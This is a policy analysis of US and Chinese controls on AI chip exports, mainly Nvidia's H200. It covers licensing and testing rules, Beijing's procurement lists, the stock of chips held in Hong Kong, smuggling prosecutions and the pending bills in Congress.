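The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as a check on the product's "performance and security". The rule itself is narrower, requiring the laboratory to confirm that four figures do not exceed those in the licence application: total processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's links to other chips, and the amount of memory in its package.

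Nvidia publishes these figures or has to supply them to BIS, so the test mostly confirms what the government has already been told. It still gives BIS better evidence than the maker's word, since firmware can set a chip's limits and an exporter might ship a faster part under an old name. The laboratory must have no stake in the sale beyond its fee and must choose the sample itself. It is therefore more independent of the seller than the Banbury inspectors, who worked for Huawei, though its task is much narrower.

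The laboratory does not have to look for a backdoor or a kill switch. The rule's phrase "technical capabilities and functions" might be broad enough to include a hidden function, but none of the listed measurements would reveal one. The certificate goes to the exporter and BIS, not to the buyer. A Chinese regulator suspicious of the H200 could therefore learn from the certificate only that the chip's performance did not exceed what Nvidia had stated.

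The test could even add to Beijing's suspicion, because it brings every shipment into the United States before delivery. There is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with an H200 the way NSA staff once tampered with network equipment bound for foreign customers. But the January rule allows no route that would exclude the possibility.

### The duty and the detour

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a shipment to Shenzhen has no commercial reason to pass through the United States. The rule creates a regulatory reason by offering case-by-case review only for exports from American territory. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips when they come from abroad. Sending an H200 through the United States can therefore get a Chinese buyer a licence that would normally be refused if the chip came straight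 from Taiwan.

On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports that threaten national security. The duty uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, which leaves chips imported for re-export as an obvious target.

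This arrangement is also much easier to defend in court than the 15 percent payment in the H20 deal, because it is a duty on imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. Critics had raised both objections to the H20 payment.

Those who think the rule serves revenue more than security can point to all of this. A chip is equally dangerous in Shenzhen whatever route it took there, and a qualified American laboratory could measure its speed in Taiwan. BIS argued that independent laboratories produce credible results, but did not explain in the rule why the testing has to take place in the United States. Trump stressed the economic benefits, saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License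 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

The government argues that the sales themselves benefit the United States. Kessler said that controlled exports of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and BIS called the change necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Lutnick had made a similar argument for the H20 more bluntly. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips give Huawei less revenue and less help in improving its own chips. Routing the chips through the United States also lets customs officers count them, which helps enforce the volume cap.

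The revenue argument explains the detour well, but not the rest of the rule. A government that only wanted money would not have capped the number of chips, and it would have allowed sales of Blackwell, which costs more and which Chinese companies prefer. The duty has also raised little. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Even if the duty applied to the full price of every chip, it would have raised only about $600 million.

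### Chinese chips for state-funded data centres

Beijing had started to bar foreign AI chips from some data centres before Trump cleared the H200. On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for more. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The government did not publish the guidance, and Reuters could not establish whether it applied nationwide. By Reuters' count of government tenders, AI data centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, so the guidance could affect a large part of the market.

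The guidance sorted projects by who had paid for them and how far along construction was. Neither is a good guide to what a data centre does. If officials feared a remote shutdown, the most dangerous chips were in finished data centres that hospitals or banks already depended on, and the reported rule treated those most leniently. The pattern fits industrial policy better, with the state using its money to find customers for Chinese chipmakers and stopping where removing chips would have wasted too much construction work.

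There are reasonable security grounds for moving state-funded data centres and early-stage projects off American chips first. State-funded centres do more government work than private ones. An early-stage project would also depend on an American supplier for years of replacement parts and expansion, so switching it first makes sense if the fear is an embargo rather than a kill switch.

Another measure from the same period is harder to connect with security. The Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou had raised electricity subsidies, cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips. The subsidies offset the cost of the extra electricity those chips need for the same work, and justifying them required no allegation about Nvidia.

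### The list of secure and reliable processors

State buyers barred from choosing Nvidia can use an official list to choose among Chinese suppliers. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre and the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Centre jointly publish the list, which gives the results of what they call a "secure and reliable" assessment. Western researchers have identified the first centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, which had also warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips. The second centre belongs to the system that protects state secrets.

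The assessors began in December 2023 with ordinary processors, operating systems and databases. All 18 processors on their first list were Chinese. The assessors added AI chips in mid-2026. ITBear's *浪潮计算机携手芯片伙伴通过安全可靠测评认证，实力锻造AI算力产业先发优势* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes the second list of 2026 as the first to include a category for chips that train and run AI models. 新浪网's *刚刚突发!国产AI 芯片信创测评结果之深度洞察!* (2026), a 9 June article on the portal Sina, counts nine certified AI chips, all Chinese. The ITBear article promotes Inspur, a server maker that works with the certified chipmakers, which partly explains its enthusiasm for the scheme.

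A third list followed in October. IT168's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, treats that list as the first to separate AI chips from other processors, which conflicts with the two reports from June. Its account of the criteria is the fullest. The assessors consider:

- how much of the key design, development and production takes place in China;
- whether the maker has proper rights to the technology;
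- whether it can keep supplying the product;
- whether it discloses known risks and maintains the product after sale.

They award one of three grades, with III the highest, and a certificate lasts three years. The October list included these processors:

| Processor | Maker | Type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng 950 | Huawei | General-purpose | III |
| 3A6000(C) and 3C3000 | Loongson | General-purpose | III |
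| Kirin 9001X | Huawei | General-purpose | II |
| KH-50000 | Zhaoxin | General-purpose | II |
| C86-4G/H | Hygon | General-purpose | II |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | AI | II |
| M100 | Kunlunxin, which grew out of Baidu | AI | I |

IT168 warns against reading the grades as a ranking of performance. They also don't mainly measure resistance to hackers. The first criterion concerns where a company does its work, so no foreign chip could do well on it, however carefully designed. Some Chinese chips would struggle too. Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which has Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory, ought to have scored badly. The Hygon and Zhaoxin processors use the x86 design, which originated with Intel, and IT168 asks whether that dependence could keep them out of the top grade.

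Counting the domestic share is a sensible test of the risk that Washington will cut off supplies, which the United States had shown to be real with ZTE, Huawei and the H20. Origin is a much weaker guide to whether a chip has a hidden function. The Chinese assessors do get privileged access. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that applicants had to submit their development documents and code. But the assessors publish only grades, so an outsider cannot tell whether they searched a chip for flaws or mostly checked where it came from. The American laboratory and the Chinese assessors answer quite different questions about AI chips, and neither publishes an answer to the question the CAC had asked about the H20.

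The duty to use the list comes from separate purchasing standards, which the finance and industry ministries issued in December 2023. Government and Communist Party bodies at township level and above must require the assessment when they buy computers and general-purpose servers. State-owned companies have received similar instructions to replace foreign technology, reportedly by 2027. The standards predate the category for AI chips and do not clearly cover AI servers, so a state-funded data centre's obligation to buy Chinese chips comes from the unpublished 2025 guidance. The list gives the data centre's managers a safe choice. IT168 expects the Ascend 950's grade to allow its use in sensitive work such as financial risk control and government language models, though each complete system would still need its own security assessment.

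### From the customs halt to the first deliveries

The customs instruction of January 2026 went further than the data centre guidance because it affected private companies too. According to Reuters, officials also called Chinese technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless they had to. The officials gave no reason and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. One source told Reuters that the wording was severe enough to amount to a ban for the time being.

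Before the end of the month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions that officials were still settling. In May Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including those three, but the chips had not arrived. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

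That month The Information reported that Chinese officials were offering companies a compromise. The companies could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries arrived in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), another Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle.

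The division between training and inference fits both the industrial-policy and the security readings of Beijing's motives. Chinese chips compete best at inference, so reserving that market for them helps domestic makers while AI developers can still train on Nvidia chips. The division also limits the damage an American cut-off could do, because losing training chips sets back a company's next model, while losing inference chips forces it to shut down services already in use.

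The January rule gave Beijing further grounds for caution. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s has to let Nvidia give the US government a list of its remote customers and a description of its security. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and an exporter that used that laboratory loses the favourable review until it finds another. Chinese reviewers must consider whether politics might interrupt a product's supply, and the American terms allow for such an interruption. As with Micron, though, no Chinese agency publicly made this argument.

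### The chips in Hong Kong

On 5 November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. The figure came from two people familiar with the matter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

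American and Chinese rules probably explain why the chips stopped in Hong Kong. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington, meanwhile, presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to put H200s in a data centre in a third country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong avoids both restrictions because it counts as part of China under American export controls, as Morrison Foerster notes, but has its own customs border with the mainland. A chip can therefore reach Hong Kong on an American licence without Beijing's permission to import it.

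The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In January Reuters had put the price for Chinese buyers at about $27,000 a chip. At that price, the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from China in the quarter to October would pay for roughly 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all the stock arrived after mid-July. Nvidia may still have owned most of it, so it would not yet count as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. Either way, far more chips had a licence to leave the United States than had permission to enter the mainland.

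The delay raised costs for Chinese AI companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Grey-market buying weakens the security explanation for the delay, because a chip that reaches Shenzhen through several unknown middlemen has had more opportunities for tampering than one that Nvidia delivers under a licence. A regulator mainly worried about implants ought to prefer the official channel. The grey market would matter less to a regulator worried about dependence, because it is too small and expensive for companies to build their business on.

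The same buyers have continued to order from Nvidia. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, it can hardly justify holding back the H200 by citing a general distrust of Nvidia's hardware. But the cards may not be delivered, and a year earlier the CAC had told companies to stop testing a similar one.

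### The position in early December 2026

Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, told analysts on 17 November that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of that generation there and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne reports that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. These sales had made up about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

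The simplest explanation is that Nvidia already has hundreds of thousands of chips waiting in Hong Kong and so has little reason to send more. Washington may also have played a part. Days before Kress spoke, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. That would help explain why BIS, part of Lutnick's department, credited its November rule on rented compute to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that week that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

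The November rule, in force since the 19th, makes Beijing's decision to hold back the H200 harder on Chinese companies. Those short of chips at home had been renting computing power abroad, and American suppliers now need a licence to supply the larger data centres they use. US licensing policy for the H200 has not changed, and the Chinese government has published no ban on the chip. Beijing would only have to approve the imports to get the stock in Hong Kong moving.

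## US claims about AI chips: Huawei's Ascend and smuggled Nvidia processors

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong had American licences. American officials have made security claims about two groups of chips that did not: Huawei's Ascend processors, which BIS told buyers worldwide to avoid, and Nvidia processors smuggled into China. In both cases officials allege violations of American export law rather than a backdoor, and a court can test that kind of claim.

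### The Ascend guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). As worded, the announcement covered a Malaysian data centre that bought Ascend servers directly from Huawei, with no American company involved.

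The department did not allege that the chips spied on anyone or that Huawei could switch them off. Its argument was about how Huawei got them made. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) describes the chips as "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". The legal reasoning goes like this:

1. Under the foreign direct product rule, making a powerful chip for a Chinese company normally requires an American licence, wherever the factory is.
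2. BIS presumes that nobody obtained one.
3. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to deal in a controlled product while knowing that a breach has occurred in connection with it. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, transporting, servicing and simply using the product.
4. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Once BIS had published its presumption, a buyer could hardly claim ignorance.

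BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin, the presumption covers any chip above the control thresholds whose designer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The newer Ascend 950 is also well above the thresholds, so the presumption covers it too. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, reads the prohibition as applying to foreign companies as well as American ones.

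Good public evidence supports part of the US claims. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a die from TSMC, which American rules barred from making chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei.

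BIS presumed that the 910D was unlawful but offered no proof. The Wall Street Journal had reported two weeks earlier that Huawei was only preparing to test the chip, so BIS warned buyers before anyone could buy one. An official could fairly defend the presumption on the grounds that SMIC's factories are full of American machines and Huawei had nowhere else to have the chip made, but the same argument applies to almost every advanced Chinese chip. If BIS is right, hardly any Chinese company can lawfully sell an AI chip of this class, even to customers in China.

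A buyer would find the presumption very hard to rebut. BIS said it did not intend to act against people who obtained a chip solely to test it, but a test of speed or security provides no evidence about licences. Taking a chip apart can show which factory made a die. A buyer would need documents from Huawei and its suppliers to show that the factory had permission, and those companies have little reason to hand them over.

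### The change of wording and China's reply

The department softened its announcement within days. The Japan Times reported that the original text had called the use of advanced Chinese chips a breach, while the new text described guidance on the "risks" of using them. This brought the announcement into line with the guidance document, which warned only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls.

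The difference matters in law because a presumption, unlike a flat statement, leaves room for a lawful chip, but it matters much less to a bank deciding whether to finance a data centre. China's commerce ministry made roughly this point, saying that the substance of the restrictions had not changed (CGTN, 2025). Lawyers drew a similar conclusion. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025) interpreted the guidance as putting companies in the United States and abroad on notice that the chips were probably tainted.

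The announcement also came one day after American and Chinese negotiators had agreed a tariff truce in Geneva, and Beijing accused Washington of undermining those talks. *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei’s AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 21 May China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American restrictions on Huawei's chips. A multinational with offices in both countries now risked breaking American rules if it used Ascend chips, and risked legal action in China if it told its Chinese subsidiary not to use them.

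### Buyers in third countries

The clearest public sign of the guidance's effect came from Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Ascend servers nationally, with 3,000 units by 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the plan on social media as proof that China was exporting its technology. A day later the deputy minister's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, and gave no reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it.

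Malaysia seems to have been avoiding trouble with Washington, because its data centre boom depended on Nvidia chips. The motives of other buyers are less clear. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand Ascend chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without closing a deal. Those customers may have feared BIS, but they may also have been put off by the chips themselves or the small quantity. Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. With too few chips to meet demand at home, Huawei would not have lost many foreign sales to a legal warning.

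American companies were likely to benefit from the guidance. BIS published it on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and its limits on chip sales abroad. That same day in Riyadh, Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its best chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. An official who wanted the world to run on American chips would have both issued the guidance and ended the rule. The security argument for the guidance is that Huawei should not profit from chips it obtained by deceiving TSMC, and that foreign sales would pay for better Huawei chips. Because the guidance fits both motives, it can't be used to tell them apart.

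### Smuggling cases in court

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, adding that the systems were massive and weighed nearly two tons.

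Prosecutors have since put a good deal of evidence on record.

| Court and date | What prosecutors allege | Route | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Buyers lied to server makers about who would use about $390 million of servers | Singapore to Malaysia | Three men charged with fraud |
| California, August 2025 | A small trading company exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged |
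| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s reached China, and agents stopped shipments of H100 computers and 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | A network exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Relabelled inside the United States | One company and its owner pleaded guilty, two other men charged |
| New York, March 2026 | Insiders sold servers to a front buyer, and at least $510 million of them went to China within weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Three people charged |

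The methods were often crude. The Florida group bought chips through a company registered as an estate agent, which prosecutors say never handled a property. In Texas, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". In the New York case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, one of the largest server builders, but not the company itself. They say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers under the scheme, and that the conspirators filled a warehouse with dummy machines for auditors to inspect. One of the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from real servers to fake ones.

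These documents are better evidence than anything either government has published about a backdoor. Prosecutors have to identify particular shipments, payments and messages, which defendants can challenge. The Texas plea is the strongest evidence among them, because the people who knew most about the deal admitted it. The other allegations remain unproven until a court rules on them or the defendants admit them.

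The size of the New York case is also evidence against Huang's argument about weight. Heavy servers are hard to hide in a suitcase but easy to send by ordinary freight if the paperwork names a plausible buyer. In most of these cases, the chips went to a real company in a country where the sale was legal and were then sent elsewhere. BIS drew on that pattern when it singled out Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries in its November 2026 rule.

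The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, and prosecutors described the chips as essential to military advantage. On the same day, Trump announced that American companies could sell H200s to China for a fee. The men in Texas were still breaking the law, since they had no licence and lied on shipping documents, but Trump's decision made it harder to argue that an H200 in China was dangerous in itself. A defender of the policy would say that licensing, unlike smuggling, lets the government know who has the chips and limit how many go to China.

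### Megaspeed

The case for the largest suspected diversion, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, has rested mostly on an investigation rather than a trial. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese games business in 2023 and quickly became one of the biggest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and Singapore's police said they were looking into the company too. Bloomberg later used trade records to show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

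The import records show how much Megaspeed bought, but not what happened to the chips afterward. Megaspeed may have moved chips to China, which would be a crime. Or it may have kept them in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented them to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed said it followed the rules. Nvidia said its staff had visited the sites and found the chips where they were supposed to be.

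Nvidia's visits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company earned billions from Megaspeed and the New York indictment describes how a warehouse can be staged for an inspection. However, nobody outside the two governments has published the serial number of any missing hardware or a photograph of a Megaspeed server in China.

### Legal routes through American and Chinese companies

Some chips reached Chinese users legally. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced one such deal. Aivres, a server maker in California, is partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres was not on the list, and as an American company it could buy from Nvidia freely. It sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecom company for about $100 million. The buyer installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

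Each step was legal, but the chain gave a Shanghai company the use of processors that Washington would not let it import. Officials who call this a loophole are making a policy judgement that it defeats the purpose of the controls, not accusing anyone of breaking the law. BIS has since acted on that judgement with its November 2026 rule on rented compute. A cluster of 2,300 Blackwells far exceeds the rule's licensing threshold.

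Some chip purchases by Chinese universities can be traced because state institutions publish tenders. Reuters reviewed such documents in January 2024 and found that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List for its military work, had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. In March 2026 Reuters reported that four universities, two of them blacklisted, had bought Supermicro servers with restricted A100s over the previous year.

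Procurement records are useful evidence because reporters can check them, the buyers had no reason to invent them, and they identify the chip. But they rarely show how the chips reached China, so they prove possession without showing who broke the law. Resellers may have held old stock that entered China before the controls began. The quantities are also tiny. Six chips can train a small research model, but a frontier developer uses tens of thousands.

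### Claims from unnamed officials

The most serious claims about smuggled chips have the least public support. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew.

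The Information had reported a similar scheme in December 2025, in which smugglers set up data centres in permitted countries, let inspectors see them, and then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such phantom data centres and found the idea far-fetched. The New York indictment three months later made the idea much more plausible, though it does not mention DeepSeek.

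These statements may well rest on a satellite image or an intercepted message, and an agency could lose its source by publishing it. But officials also had reasons to make the claim public. Those who wanted tighter controls could use it to show that Chinese progress depended on stolen American hardware, while supporters of sales could use it to argue that the controls were failing. Until someone produces a shipment or a serial number, the DeepSeek claim is about as unproven as the CAC's claim about the H20, although courts have shown that the general smuggling method is real.

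### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

In early November 2026, allegations emerged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang resigned within days, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

Huang answered questions from two House committees for 12 hours behind closed doors on 1 December, and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened the Senate hearing by saying that national security "was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about diversion as part of a deliberate strategy to profit from it, according to the Associated Press article *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

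Huang conceded that smugglers had probably taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a complicated supply chain. He said Nvidia had complied with export law and had never intentionally diverted its technology. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* that he also told senators that officials had never warned him of possible intelligence ties. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia's general counsel had given separate testimony that contradicted Huang's.

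No charges over the allegation are public, so it remains a suspicion, and outsiders do not know what it is based on. It is also not publicly known whether anyone obtained Nvidia's secrets, influenced where its chips went, or used Huang's access to the president, all of which matter for policy. Huang's concession about smuggling adds little to the court cases, but it reverses the claim he made in May 2025.

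Lutnick, whose department licenses the chips, is due to testify on 17 December, and the Senate has voted to subpoena him if he does not appear.

### The three bills

Congress was already considering three measures that would restrict Chinese access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Their sponsors wanted to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the versions negotiators had settled on by early December.

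The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which the Republican Jim Banks sponsors in the Senate, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another Republican, Dave McCormick, backs added language on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS already presumes denial of licences for Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from clearing the chip in a trade deal, the way Trump cleared the H20 and H200.

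According to Faisal, the *Chip Security Act* would require the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' locations or monitor their inventories. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) states that the bill, as drafted, would allow several methods, including facility inspections, company statements and signals that show a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

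Bill Foster, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, disputes that. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. On 30 November Nvidia announced that its customers abroad who specialise in renting out AI compute would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. That makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is impossible, though tracking processors for willing customers is easier than catching smugglers.

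The *MATCH Act* would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Of the three bills, this one has the clearest commercial beneficiaries, because American toolmakers have long complained that US rules hand Chinese customers to foreign rivals. It would also do the most to slow SMIC, and therefore Huawei.

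Warren supports all three bills, as do Republicans who agree with her on little else. Opponents say the measures would hurt American companies without helping security. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, by former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), argues for a defence bill without the measures in the interest of the AI chip industry. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two chip designers were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Beijing objected in July that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

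As of 5 December, the three measures look set to be in the final defence bill, but negotiators have not published the text and both chambers still have to vote on it. Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, notes that he had not publicly supported the measures before.

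Trump could veto the bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign it to get the military spending it contains. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group favours tighter controls. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent.

### What the allegation changed

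These bills predate the scandal. Foster and his colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Banks had his bill in the Senate's defence package by mid-July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That was nearly four months before anyone publicly mentioned a spy.

But in 2025 the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, and negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A few committee leaders negotiate the final text of a defence bill in private, so one reluctant chairman can be enough to kill a provision. When Mills described Nvidia and AMD's lobbying in September, it was reasonable to expect the same outcome as in 2025.

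The documented smuggling had not persuaded Scott, the last holdout. He endorsed the measures a year after the Texas guilty plea and almost nine months after the New York indictment. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters on 10 November that the news about Huang made the legislation more likely to pass. Many of them wanted it to pass and so had an interest in saying this, but the order of events supports them.

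Part of the reason is probably that the allegation put Nvidia's leadership under suspicion, and Huang was also the company's most effective advocate with the president. In the court cases, Nvidia appears as a supplier that other people deceived, so a senator could deplore the smuggling, praise the prosecutors and still accept Nvidia's view that new rules would only hurt an American champion. The allegation made voting with Nvidia embarrassing, which a warehouse of dummy servers had not done.

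Democrats also gained seats in the November elections, and Trump had reportedly approved curbs on Nvidia that Lutnick then stalled, so the White House may have been less attached to Nvidia's position than it was in 2025. Scott might have come round even without the scandal.

The bills address the documented smuggling much better than they address the allegation. Even if Huang's account is entirely true, the New York case is a strong reason to know where exported servers are. Restrictions on Dutch lithography machines would do nothing about the alleged conduct, and none of the three measures, as reported, deals with foreign intelligence contacts at chip companies. Supporters can reasonably reply that politicians often need a scandal before they do something sensible. But a law passed because of an unproven claim may look like an overreaction if the claim is discredited, even where the court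 evidence would have justified the law.

Chinese regulators will also watch whether the defence bill passes with the Chip Security Act in it. When the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, the company could answer that Congress had only proposed tracking. If the act passes, Nvidia will no longer be able to say that about any advanced chip it ships afterwards.

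## Which security claims can be checked, and by whom

Whether outsiders can check a security allegation depends on what specifically an official has alleged and on who holds the designs, records or chips. Prosecutors could document the smuggling cases because shipments generate invoices and messages, but there are no such records for a kill switch that nobody has used.

### Five kinds of claim

Allegations about telecom equipment and AI chips fall into five kinds. A single official statement often combines several, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

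| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden implant exists | The circuit or code itself, which another laboratory can examine, plus some sign of intent | No single test. A full match with a trusted design rules out later tampering, but not a backdoor in the design | The designer and the factory hold the designs, and buyers hold the chips |
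| A flaw could be exploited | A working attack on the version in use | A fix, for that flaw only | Anyone with the product and enough skill, though the maker has the source code |
| A foreign state could compel the vendor | Laws, court records and known orders | Courts that let the vendor refuse, and proof that they have done so | Laws are public, but only the vendor and the state see secret orders |
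| The product is in the wrong hands or place | Serial numbers, shipping and payment records, or a signed reply from the chip | The same chip, running at its licensed site | Sellers, buyers, customs officers and data centre operators |
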